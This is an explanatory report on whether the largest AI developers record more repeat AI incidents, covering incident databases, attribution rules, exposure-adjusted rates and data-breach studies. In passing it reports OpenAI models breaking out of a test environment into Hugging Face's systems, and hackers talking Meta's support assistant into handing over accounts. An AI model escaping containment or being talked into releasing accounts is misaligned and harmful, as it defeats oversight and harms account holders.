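# Repeated AI incidents and developer size: whether the largest developers have more of them, and why

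## Incidents, repeats, size and rates: what is being compared

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Public databases of these incidents list a few large developers many times. Size itself may make a developer more likely to have repeat incidents, or something that comes with size, such as having more users, may explain the pattern.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mainly from news reports, includes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that caused the arrest of an innocent person. Deliberate harm, such as a fraudster's use of a cloned voice, can also count as an AI incident. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, the database's director, McGregor (2026), rejected the words "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because they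 leave out intentional harm.

### What the databases count

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the three main databases and has the most detailed definition. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The monitor separately labels events that could plausibly lead to such harm as "hazards".

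AIID defines incidents more broadly. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), both alleged harm and near harm count, provided the event would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time, that is a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't, because the safeguard worked. The third database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, also includes events that only might have caused harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Two databases can therefore give different totals for the same developer in the same year even if neither contains a mistake.

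The databases also collect incidents in different ways. Anyone can submit a report to AIID, and human editors decide what to do with it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents there, built from 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. According to the paper, most contributors just read about an incident and pass the article on. The work is less widely shared than those figures suggest, since AIID credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, about six in ten of the 1,460. AIAAIC also accepts public submissions.

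The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The models then classify the individual articles as a check, and if most of an event's articles are classified as hazards, the event is too. Another model writes the summary and records details such as the type of harm and the country. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, several times AIID's total. Much of that difference comes from how each database merges reports.

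The AI Incident Database (AIID) assigns one number to each event or traceable episode, and editors attach later articles, lawsuits, recalls and regulators' notices to that number. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the database, gave the example of incident 3, which combined 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Counting incident numbers would record these crashes as one incident, with no repeat.

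Mass-market software raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that a translation system or a chatbot can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way. Editors can't write up every case, so AIID uses the term "variant" for a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harm. Editors can file a variant under the known incident, or open a new one if grouping the events would hide different actors or places. Some entries cover a whole class of harm from the start. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, with two entries accounting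 for nearly all of them.

The OECD's monitor errs the other way, by splitting one incident into several events. It compares each new event's summary with the ten most similar existing ones and uses a language model to judge whether they belong together. But it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Court cases and follow-up stories can appear months later. In a similar search of the monitor, limited to the United States, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, so a count of repeats based on the raw entries would mostly have measured repeated news coverage.

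In AIID, the developer is the person or organisation that built, trained, supplied or materially produced the AI technology, and the deployer is whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used it. One company can be both, as with Waymo, which builds a driving system and runs robotaxis on it. The two can also be unrelated. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, the law firm is the deployer and the chatbot's maker is the developer, if the sources identify the chatbot. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess that the developer is OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because many people use their products. If no source names the maker, the entry can carry a general label such as "generative AI developers", which doesn't add to any company's total.

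They also tell editors to keep a parent company separate from its subsidiaries. Waymo's incidents therefore don't automatically count towards its owner, Alphabet, and a researcher who wants Alphabet's total has to decide whether to add them. The guide warns that a company's high count may come from a broad range of products or past labelling habits, and doesn't automatically measure its size or safety. Even cleaning up duplicate company names can change the totals when no new incident has occurred.

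The other two databases are harder to use for counting incidents by developer. *Why We Need to Know More*, a field-by-field comparison from 2022, listed "Operator(s)" as AIAAIC's field for the responsible party, whereas AIID recorded a system's developer separately from the party responsible for the system. AIAAIC may have changed its fields since. The OECD's list of details for its monitor includes industry, country and affected stakeholders, but not developer or deployer. AIID is therefore the natural starting point, though its editorial choices affect the counts.

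### Repeat incidents and recurring failures

A repeat incident is a second or later incident attributed to the same organisation, even if the cause is different. The recurrence of a failure is a narrower term for the same kind of failure happening again at an organisation where it was already known.

Among the vehicle incidents that Paeth and colleagues discuss, one involved unexpected braking on a highway and another a misread stop sign. If one manufacturer's cars do both, the manufacturer has a repeat incident, which may mean only that it has many cars on the road. If its cars keep braking without reason after the company has learned of the fault, the failure has recurred, which is some evidence that the company didn't fix it.

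Public databases are much better at showing repeats than recurrences. An AIID entry gives the date of the harm, but it has no standard field for when the developer learned of the fault. A product can also keep its name while the model inside it changes, so two incidents listed under one chatbot's name may involve quite different systems. Under the variant rule, editors can fold a similar event into an existing entry, so a developer whose product keeps failing in one way may show fewer incidents than a developer whose products fail in a new way each time. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

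### What "largest" can mean

A developer can be large by revenue, staff, number of users, number of AI systems in service, or training compute (the amount of calculation used to make its models). Companies rank differently depending on the measure.

OpenAI shows most clearly how a developer's size depends on the measure used. Mengesha and colleagues cite 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, which puts the company among the most widely used technology firms in the world. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which also ranks high by use, have far fewer staff than Alphabet or Amazon. The older companies also rank higher by number of systems in service, since they run dozens of search, advertising, recommendation and speech systems, while OpenAI and Anthropic have a few products that very many people use. Ranking by training compute favours the makers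 of the most advanced models, but it is a poor measure of the size of a company that runs hundreds of small ones.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personas, doesn't match any of the usual ideas of a large developer. Mengesha and colleagues use figures of 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. That is large compared with most software, though small compared with ChatGPT. The figures for the two products aren't strictly comparable, because ChatGPT's count weekly users and Character.AI's count monthly users. A developer that sells access to its models also reaches people through other firms' products, and its own user count may leave them out.

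The claim that "large developers have more repeat incidents" could be true on one of these measures and false on another. The most useful measure for comparing safety is the one closest to the opportunity for harm, usually some measure of use.

### What equal safety would look like

Mengesha and colleagues call that opportunity "exposure". Depending on the system, it may be users, miles driven, tasks run or systems in service. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Aviation has used such rates for decades. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970, adjusted for the miles passengers fly.

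Raw counts can mislead because the number of incidents can rise while the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, while the rate fell from about 60 per hundred conversations to about 33. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data to every company's chatbots.

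For repeat incidents the distortion is worse, and a little probability theory shows why. Suppose every developer has the same incident rate r, and a given developer has exposure E over a year. It can then expect rE incidents. If incidents happen independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of no incident is e^(−rE), and the chance of exactly one is rE × e^(−rE). Subtract both from 1 and what remains is the chance of at least two:

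P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−rE)(1 + rE)

When rE is small, the chance of a repeat is close to (rE)²/2. A small developer that doubles its users therefore doubles its expected incidents but roughly quadruples its chance of a repeat.

Take an invented rate of 0.02 incidents per million users a year, the same for everybody.

| Users | Expected incidents in a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
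|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.47% |
| 20 million | 0.4 | 33% | 6.2% |
| 50 million | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 million | 2 | 86% | 59% |
| 400 million | 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The firm with 100 million users has 20 times as many users as the firm with 5 million and about 127 times the chance of a repeat, though both are equally safe for each user. If twenty firms with 5 million users each replaced the large one, the same number of people would use products of the same quality, and the expected total would still be two incidents a year. But the chance that at least one of the twenty has a repeat would be only about 9%, against 59% for the single large firm, because the incidents would be spread over more firms.

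The rule on subsidiaries matters for the same reason. If a database records the firm with 100 million users as two companies of 50 million each, the chance that at least one of them has a repeat is 46%, compared with 59% for the single firm.

The gap between the large and small firms' chances of a repeat depends on how many incidents a database includes. If editors kept only the most serious tenth, the rate would drop to 0.002 and the large firm's chance of a repeat would be about 350 times the small firm's. At ten times the original rate, it would be less than four times the small firm's, because the large firm would be almost certain to have a repeat and the small firm would have a 26% chance. Repeats will therefore tend to look more concentrated among large developers in strict databases than in broad ones, even when all developers are equally safe.

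The number of large developers with repeat incidents should therefore be compared with the number expected if all developers had the same rate. A researcher would estimate each developer's exposure, use one common rate to calculate its chance of a repeat, and add up those chances for the large developers. If more of them had repeats than this sum predicts, there could be several explanations. Their products might be more dangerous per use, people might report their failures more often, or one incident might make the next more likely, which the formula does not allow for. Exposure, E, is hard to estimate because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, figures on deployment and use either don't exist or aren't public for most kinds of AI harm.

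## How unevenly recorded AI incidents are spread across developers

Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the AI incidents that researchers have matched to US securities filings. The figure comes from the largest count so far, by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026). *Whose Risks Count?* combined AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor into one list of 9,001 incidents, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. It compared the incidents with companies' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI went on to cause.

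The comparison covers only about a fifth of the list. Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved a company that files with the SEC, which mostly means a company whose shares trade in the United States. The comparison also required a suitable filing from both before and after the incident, which excluded 329 and left 1,901. The other 6,771 incidents involved private companies, public bodies, individuals, or parties the sources did not name.

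The most important omission is OpenAI, which the 76% excludes because it is privately owned. OpenAI has more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, so it must have more than Amazon's 150 in the matched set. TikTok, Anthropic and X have the next most incidents among private companies. *The AI Incident Disclosure Shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, has the same gap because it also traced AI incidents into SEC filings.

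The five companies' share of the whole list is much smaller and can be estimated from the published figures. They account for 76% of 1,901 incidents, or about 1,445. Of the 329 dropped incidents, 144 involved companies that had not yet filed an annual report, so they did not involve the five, which have all traded publicly for many years. The other 185 could involve the five.

| Incidents counted | Number | Share held by the five companies |
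|---|---|---|
| With a suitable SEC filing before and after | 1,901 | 76% |
| Involving any SEC-registered company | 2,230 | 65–73% |
| All incidents | 9,001 | 16–18% |

The last row probably understates the five companies' share, because it counts every incident without a named company as someone else's. In 1,706 cases of deliberate misuse, the sources name no organisation that built or ran the system. If the five companies had built the tools used in all of them, their share of the full list would be about 37%. They almost certainly didn't, but the records alone can't rule out a share well above 18%.

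### How the study attributes an incident to a company

A large language model did most of the attribution. It read each incident's database entry and the linked articles, and named the "provider" and the "deployer" as the EU's AI Act defines them. A provider is roughly what AIID calls a developer, except that it must put the system on the market or into service under its own name. The model had to support each answer with a quotation and was instructed not to copy the databases' own labels.

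An incident was then linked to an SEC-registered company if that company, or a brand or subsidiary it owned, was the provider or deployer. Instagram's incidents are therefore counted under Meta, and a parent company such as Alphabet will have a higher total here than in AIID, which lists subsidiaries separately.

An incident can also be counted against a company that used a system another firm built. In December 2018, a warehouse machine punctured a can of bear repellent and sent 24 Amazon workers to hospital. Amazon was the deployer, but the articles don't say who made the machine. The 76% therefore covers incidents in which the five companies built the system, ran it, or both. The share for developers alone could be higher or lower.

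When an incident involves several companies, the paper divides it equally among the deployers, and counts it against the providers only if no deployer can be identified. A private person who uses a chatbot doesn't count as a deployer, so the incident in which Google's Gemini told a student to die was counted against Alphabet. Counting deployers first lowers the totals of developers whose systems other businesses run.

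It also leaves out the maker of a component, such as a general-purpose model inside another firm's product. A check in the paper that included these makers added only 53 incidents, including 11 through Alphabet and 10 through Meta. But the check covered only SEC-registered companies, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell models to many other businesses.

On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 across all the labels (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A second, smaller model independently coded a tenth of the incidents. The two models' labels agreed well on providers (0.86 to 0.92 over three runs) and less well on deployers (0.66 to 0.84). The lower agreement on deployers matters because incidents are credited first to deployers in the company totals.

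Duplicates are a more serious concern. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,129 come from the OECD's monitor, which tends to split one story into several events. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to merge such records, but told it to keep them apart when unsure, because a wrong merge would erase a real incident. This is sensible for a study of disclosure, but it can inflate a count of repeat incidents, especially for famous companies, whose long-running stories are the most likely to leave duplicates. They also checked pairs of records that the first pass might have separated, so the effect may be small, but they don't estimate it.

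### Incidents per company

The company-level results cover 145 firms. The five with the most incidents average about 289 each, while the other 140 average a little over three each, or about 456 in total.

Those 140 are a selected group. The paper identifies 328 SEC-registered companies with at least one incident, and more than half of these have no matched incident credited to them. When all 328 are counted, the companies outside the top five average about two incidents each (between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on who was responsible for the 185 uncertain incidents). A few have far more, including Apple with 72, so most of the others probably have one or two.

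A study of repeats needs the number of companies with exactly one incident, which can't be worked out from an average. The published results do show that at least thirteen companies had two or more incidents, because thirteen had both a system failure and a "social system harm", the paper's term for damage to the information environment, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. A full count is possible from the released dataset, the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC), which lists the parties to each incident, including private companies.

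These totals can combine unrelated failures. In November 2024, Gemini sent the message to the student, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet therefore had a repeat incident within a month, but not a recurring failure, since the products, victims and causes were all different.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a page for each organisation, but counting the entries on a developer's page is an unreliable way to measure how many incidents its AI caused. The *OpenAI* page groups incidents by OpenAI's role, and one group covers incidents in which OpenAI was harmed. That group includes an entry on Storm-2139, a criminal network that allegedly used stolen credentials to make deepfakes. It also includes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face,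 a company that hosts AI models. Counting everything on the page would include cases where OpenAI was a victim. Leaving out the "harmed" group could miss one of the clearest cases of a model causing harm, unless the entry also appears under another role.

The names used also make developers hard to count. The same page lists "ChatGPT" as a developer, for instance in the case of a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion with invented citations, and has entries for "Chatbot developers" and "Large language model developers". A researcher who counted distinct names would count one developer as several and overstate the number of organisations with few incidents.

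### Older counts from AIID

Earlier tallies of AIID also find a few companies at the top, though not always the same ones. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 48 incidents that mentioned Facebook, 40 for Tesla, 39 for OpenAI, 33 for Google and 24 for Amazon. Together the five appeared in over 35% of all incidents. The tally is undated, but Facebook's 48 were 9% of the total, which implies that the database held little more than 500 incidents. Surfshark counted a company if an incident mentioned it, which is a looser test than whether the company built or ran the system.

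That 35% is about twice the 16–18% in the table above. The difference doesn't show a trend, because the two studies cover different lists of five companies (Surfshark's includes OpenAI, and the later one includes Microsoft) and the later study draws on three databases.

Among incidents since 2015 whose developer was one of the ten most often reported, an undated version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put OpenAI first with 14% and Meta second with 10%. The tracker classifies AIID's entries with a language model. According to the same page, the developer is unknown in almost half of all incidents.

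The two percentages are also odd. If ten developers account for all the incidents and the top two have 14% and 10%, the other eight must share 76% with none above 10%, so they would be almost level. Surfshark's counts fall much faster, with fifth place at half of first. Perhaps "unknown" took one of the ten places and a large part of the total. Either way, the 14% is weak evidence of how concentrated incidents are. The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so the shares may have changed.

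In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) sorted 962 AIID incidents, downloaded in March 2025, by whether the developer and the deployer were known and whether they were the same party. They did this to see who responds publicly after a failure. In many incidents, a major technology company was both the developer and the deployer. Another group of incidents had no known developer or deployer, and most of those involved deepfakes. They warn that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics from the database.

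They also found between 1 and 58 reports per incident, which is a reason to count incidents rather than reports. On OpenAI's page, the entry about a shooting at Florida State University has 46 reports, while the one about Scarlett Johansson's complaint over a voice like hers has 14. Counting reports would give the first more than three times the weight of the second.

The developers with the most recorded incidents have changed over time as products have changed. Surfshark found no Facebook incidents before 2014 and a peak of 13 in 2020. Tesla had none until 2016. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that OpenAI's incident count jumped in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI was then far smaller than Facebook or Google.

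### Behaviour failures and misuse

Most of the evidence for concentration comes from failures of AI products, and very little from deepfake fraud or other misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted 9,001 incidents into seven risk domains and matched 1,901 of them to company filings. Malicious use made up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, while AI safety, failures and limitations made up 13% of all incidents and 30% of the matched ones. The researchers matched about half of the incidents in the safety domain, but only about 4% of the misuse incidents.

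The difference probably arises because a chatbot's bad answer appears under its maker's brand and a crashed car has a badge on it, while a fake video usually carries no sign of the software that made it. The AI Incident Database's editors file such cases under general labels, and its *Unknown AI developers* page includes one about a manipulated video of Moldova's economic development minister. Thousands of these fakes could come from a few tools or from hundreds, so nobody can tell from the records whether misuse is more or less concentrated than behaviour failures.

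Even when a misuse incident is recorded under a company's name, that company may not have built the tool used. For example, fraudsters have run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. Meta is linked to the fraud because its platform carried the advertisements, regardless of whose software made the deepfakes.

The study's closest available category to behaviour failures is "system failures", which covers unreliable systems, false information and attacks on AI systems. This is slightly too broad because it includes incidents that attackers set off, such as one in April 2026 when hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts.

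The study matched 378 system failures between 2024 and 2026. It gives company names only for the 307 whose type of risk appeared in the company's filings. Of those, 165 involved Alphabet, 56 Tesla, 39 Meta and 21 Microsoft. Even if none of the other 71 were theirs, these four companies had about 74% of the matched system failures, and Alphabet alone had about 44%. Among listed companies, then, system failures are about as concentrated as incidents in general, and possibly more so.

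The pattern was different a few years earlier. Of the 92 system failures matched for 2016 to 2019, all 36 whose risk type appeared in filings involved Tesla, which had warned investors about its driver-assistance features since early 2016. The shift from Tesla to Alphabet partly reflects what companies chose to disclose, so it only roughly shows whose systems were failing. Still, it is consistent with AI incidents moving from cars towards chatbots and search.

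The growth of misuse also affects any figure calculated as a share of the whole database. Malicious use is now the largest domain in AIID, and the great majority of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*. In its *Incident timeline*, systems that generate video, voice or images account for around half of reported incidents, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. As entries without a known developer accumulate, the largest developers' share of the total will shrink even if their products fail as often as before.

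### What the counts say about size

The companies with the most incidents are large by most measures, but their ranking doesn't closely follow size. Apple has several times Tesla's revenue and 72 matched incidents of all kinds. Tesla has at least 92 from system failures alone, a total that combines 36 from 2016–19 with 56 from 2024–26 and excludes the years between. OpenAI has more incidents than Amazon or Microsoft, with a small fraction of their staff. If size does affect the number of incidents, revenue and number of employees alone can't explain the ranking. What a company's AI does and how many people use it would also have to matter.

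None of these counts relates incidents to developers' revenue, staff or users, so none tests whether size predicts repeat incidents. The SEC sample also includes only companies that have had at least one incident. Estimating how much size raises the chance of an incident would require data on developers with none, which the databases don't list. Small developers are also poorly represented among companies that file with the SEC, since most start-ups are private. Comparing Alphabet with the rest of the sample therefore mostly means comparing a very large company with other established ones.

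News coverage also distorts the recorded counts. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, which would raise the totals of the firms at the top.

The five leading companies average nearly 290 incidents each, so they would have had repeat incidents at almost any level of safety. The gap between them and the other 323 companies listed in the study is more informative than whether they had repeats. The five average roughly 120 to 175 times as many incidents per company, depending on who was responsible for the 185 uncertain ones. If all these companies had the same incident rate and the same chance of having an incident recorded, the five would need, on average, 120 to 175 times the exposure of the rest. That is quite possible for firms such as Alphabet and Meta, whose services have billions of users, when many of the others may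 run a single AI tool on a few thousand customers or job applicants.

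## What studies of repeated data breaches found about organisation size

Data security is one of the few fields where researchers have compared incidents with organisation size. Large companies have more data breaches than small ones, and the most direct study found that they are also more likely to have repeat breaches. But none of the studies below measured breaches per customer, record or employee, so they don't show that large organisations are worse at protecting data.

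A data breach puts personal information, such as medical files or card numbers, at risk. Some breaches are intrusions, in which an outsider enters an organisation's systems without permission. Others are accidents, such as a lost laptop or an email sent to the wrong person.

Disclosure laws make data breaches easier to count than AI incidents. In 2003, California's law became the first in the United States to require companies to tell people when their data was breached, and all fifty states had such a law by 2018. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), a non-profit organisation, compiles a public list of breaches from government agencies and news sites. At least three of the papers discussed here use that list, so its gaps affect them all. The list may be more likely to miss breaches at small organisations. *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?* (Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues,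 2018) reports that California's law requires organisations to notify the authorities only when a breach affects 500 or more records, and an organisation with few records will reach that number less often.

### Size and the chance of any breach

The most detailed evidence on size comes from attacks on US-listed companies. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, started with 6,328 breaches from 2005 to 2017 listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC). They kept only those in which an outsider used hacking or malware to take personal information from a listed company, which left 307 attacks on 224 companies. They then compared company-years with an attack to almost 55,000 company-years without one.

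The companies that suffered attacks were much larger, with median assets of $10.3 billion against $0.8 billion for the rest. Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue, accounted for about 52% of the company-years with an attack and 11% of those without. These shares imply that a Fortune 500 company had about a 2.2% chance of a successful attack in a given year, compared with about 0.25% for any other listed company.

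Large companies also differ from small ones in age, profits and industry. To account for these differences, Kamiya and colleagues used a probit regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the probability of an event while the others stay fixed. They measured size by total assets and included Fortune 500 membership as a separate variable. Companies with more assets were more likely to be attacked, as were Fortune 500 members, and associations this strong would very rarely arise by chance.

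Probit coefficients are hard to interpret because their effect depends on a company's initial chance. For a company with the sample's average chance of 0.47% a year, the coefficient for size implies that ten times the assets would raise the chance to about 1.7%, three and a half times the average. Joining the Fortune 500 as well would raise it to about 3.6%, nearly eight times the average.

Part of the effect of size may come from how the researchers assigned attacks to companies. Kamiya and colleagues counted an attack on an unlisted subsidiary against its listed parent, so an attack on the retailer Kmart counted against Sears. Subsidiaries account for 144 of the 307 attacks. A large group has many subsidiaries and so more chances to appear in the data. The effect of size would probably be smaller in a dataset that recorded subsidiaries separately, as the AI Incident Database does.

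### Size and repeat breaches

Of the 224 companies, 51 were attacked more than once, and those 51 had 134 of the 307 attacks. But the regression doesn't test whether size predicts a repeat. It counts several attacks in one year as a single event, and it treats a company's third year with an attack the same as its first.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied repeated breaches in *How do repeated data breaches affect firm policies?* Across 1,014 breaches at US companies, large firms were more likely to have repeats, according to *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*, a summary from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, where two of the researchers work. So were firms with high institutional ownership (much of their stock is held by pension funds and similar investors) and firms that spent more on research and development, capital projects or advertising.

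UCCS gives the direction of these associations but not their strength. It also says the breaches happened between 2021 and 2024, which is probably a mistake, because the article's identifier dates from 2023.

Some of the other characteristics may also reflect size. Large companies spend more in total on R&D and advertising than small ones, so unless the analysis divided spending by assets or sales, those results partly repeat the result for size. High spending could also be a response to repeated breaches, since Peng and colleagues found that firms increase both R&D and advertising after them.

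Large firms would be expected to have more repeat breaches even if they fixed their security after a breach as well as small firms do, because they are more likely to be attacked in any one year. Under the Poisson formula given earlier, which assumes that one attack doesn't change the chance of the next, a listed company with a 0.47% chance of attack each year has about a 0.18% chance of two or more attacks over 13 years. A company with ten times the assets is three and a half times as likely to be attacked in any one year, but its chance of two or more attacks over the same period is about 2%, or eleven times as high. To show that large firms fix their security less well, a study would need to find that size matters more for the second breach than for the first.

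Two related papers used correlations. In one, *Is Bigger Safer?*, Alqahtani, Chen and colleagues compared US breaches from 2005 to 2017 with public information about the affected organisations. They had consumers in mind, such as someone choosing between a big international bank and a small community bank. They found that size and name recognition both correlated with a higher risk of a breach, but called the study an initial one.

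The follow-up, Alqahtani and Chen's *Statistical analysis of relationships of US organisations' size, popularity, age and location*, is closer to a study of repeated breaches because it looked at how often organisations had them. It measured size by revenue, number of employees, population served or enrolment, depending on the organisation. Many of these measures correlated with the frequency of breaches, as did some measures of popularity, age or location. But separate correlations can't show whether size or popularity is responsible, since large organisations are usually better known. Popularity was also measured by the number of Google search results, which may rise after a breach because news sites write about it.

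### The time between one breach and the next

Buckman and colleagues studied how long organisations go between one breach and the next. They used 2,488 breaches from the PRC's list that were made public between 2010 and 2016. These occurred at 2,221 organisations, including businesses, hospitals, schools and government bodies. Of these organisations, 172 had more than one breach, and none had more than ten. Together, those 172 had 267 breaches after their first.

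Those 267 are concentrated in fewer organisations than they would be if every organisation had the same breach rate. In that case, a Poisson calculation that allows for the data leaving out organisations with no breach gives about 247 organisations with repeats, compared with the actual 172. Size could be one reason for the difference, but so could industry, the quality of security, or an effect of the first breach itself.

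To study the gaps, Buckman and colleagues used a hazard model. The hazard is the rate at which organisations that have not yet had another breach go on to have one. In the simplest version, the rate stays constant over time. An organisation with hazard h then has this chance of another breach within t years:

P(another breach within t years) = 1 − e^(−ht)

Each characteristic of the organisation or its last breach multiplies the hazard by a fixed number, called the hazard ratio. A hypothetical hazard of 0.1 a year gives a 26% chance of another breach within three years. A hazard ratio of 0.36 would cut that chance to about 10%.

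The model also uses data from organisations with no recorded second breach. If an organisation had one breach at the start of 2014 and no more by the end of 2016, the researchers know only that the gap before any second breach is at least three years. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Apple had breaches dated January 2011 and January 2014, so it provides one complete gap of three years and one censored gap that starts in 2014.

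Each breach is dated to when it became public. Yahoo disclosed its 2013 and 2014 breaches within months of each other, so they would count as months apart.

Medical organisations had a hazard ratio of 0.36, businesses outside retail and finance 0.40, and educational institutions 0.46. Financial and retail companies had ratios close to 1. The paper doesn't give the baseline for these ratios, so it is safer to compare the industries with one another. Financial companies had about three times the hazard of medical organisations.

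The type of the earlier breach also mattered. The hazard ratio was 0.27 after a hack, 0.31 after the loss or theft of a portable device, 0.37 after a breach of paper records and 0.45 after an accidental disclosure. Buckman and colleagues suggest that technical flaws may be easier to fix than employees' habits. All four ratios are relative to breaches of an unspecified type, a small and poorly documented group that makes up only 2.5% of the records, or about 60.

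The hazard model doesn't include organisation size, which the paper leaves to later research. Industry may partly reflect size, for instance if the banks on the list are larger than the clinics. The number of records lost is a better substitute, because an organisation can't lose more records than it holds. Organisations that had lost more records tended to have another breach sooner. Each tenfold increase in records lost raised the hazard of another breach by 9% if the paper used base-10 logarithms, as its summary table implies, or by 21% if it used natural logarithms, as it states. The paper gives the increase as 108% because it misreads the hazard ratio of 1.086 as the increase.

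Some of the variation comes from reporting. Organisations in states that require notice to the attorney general had a 48% higher hazard, and Buckman and colleagues attribute this to more breaches reaching the PRC's list.

The same four researchers later studied whether stricter laws prevent repeat breaches (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019, *Fool Me Twice?*). They followed 4,622 firms from the year of their first breach until 2016 and looked at five features of state laws, including exemptions for encrypted data and consumers' right to sue the firm. Only the right to sue was clearly associated with later breaches. Firms had 0.054 fewer breaches a year where it applied.

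The paper presents this as a 50% reduction from an average of 0.108 breaches a year. But 0.108 is the constant in the regression. The average in the data is 0.036, which is smaller than the reduction, so the 50% is not a reliable estimate of the law's effect. The law may well reduce breaches, as the result held up in three other versions of the analysis.

*Fool Me Twice?* does not show whether large firms have more repeat breaches. It uses fixed effects, a method that compares each firm only with itself at other times. This removes lasting differences between firms, including most differences in size. It guards against the finding on laws being an effect of size, but it also makes the effect of size impossible to estimate. The paper also counts a firm with breaches in two states as two firms, which hides some repeat breaches at large companies.

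In the later paper, a larger breach was followed by fewer later ones, which seems to contradict the hazard model. Both could be right, because the hazard model compares organisations with one another, while the later paper compares each firm with itself. Organisations with many records may have more breaches than others but still take the most care after their own worst breach.

### Breaches relative to size

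The studies give good evidence that large organisations are more likely to have a breach and some evidence that they are more likely to have a repeat, but none that they have more breaches relative to their size. Writers on the subject can easily confuse these three claims.

| Study | Sample | Measure of size | Finding on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues | 307 attacks on listed US companies, 2005–2017 | Assets, Fortune 500 membership | Large companies more likely to suffer an attack in a given year |
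| Peng and colleagues | 1,014 breaches at US companies | Firm size | Large firms more likely to have repeats |
| Alqahtani and Chen | US organisations of several types | Revenue, employees, population served, enrolment | Many measures correlated with more frequent breaches |
| Buckman and colleagues | 2,488 breaches, 2010–2016 | None | Not tested |
| *Fool Me Twice?* | 4,622 firms, 2005–2016 | None | Not tested |

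The probit results allow a rough estimate for the third claim. Compared with a company that had the average chance of attack, a company with ten times the assets had three and a half times the chance, or nearly eight times if it was also in the Fortune 500. Either way, the larger company would suffer fewer attacks per dollar of assets. This doesn't hold for every company, because the combined effect of assets and Fortune 500 membership can exceed tenfold when the smaller company's chance of attack is below average.

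Assets are also a poor measure of exposure to breaches. An online shop with few assets can hold far more personal data than a manufacturer with expensive factories. The number of records held would be a better measure of exposure to hacks, and the number of employees or devices would be a better measure of exposure to lost laptops.

Total breach counts make small organisations look riskier than they are, because there are far more small organisations than large ones. *Fool Me Twice?* reports that 91.6% of the breaches it studied took place at small and medium-sized businesses or at local organisations such as hospitals and schools.

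### Why larger organisations might have more breaches

Kamiya and colleagues considered whether hackers target companies with the most valuable information, which tend to be large and well known, or companies with weak defences, which are more likely to be small or short of money.

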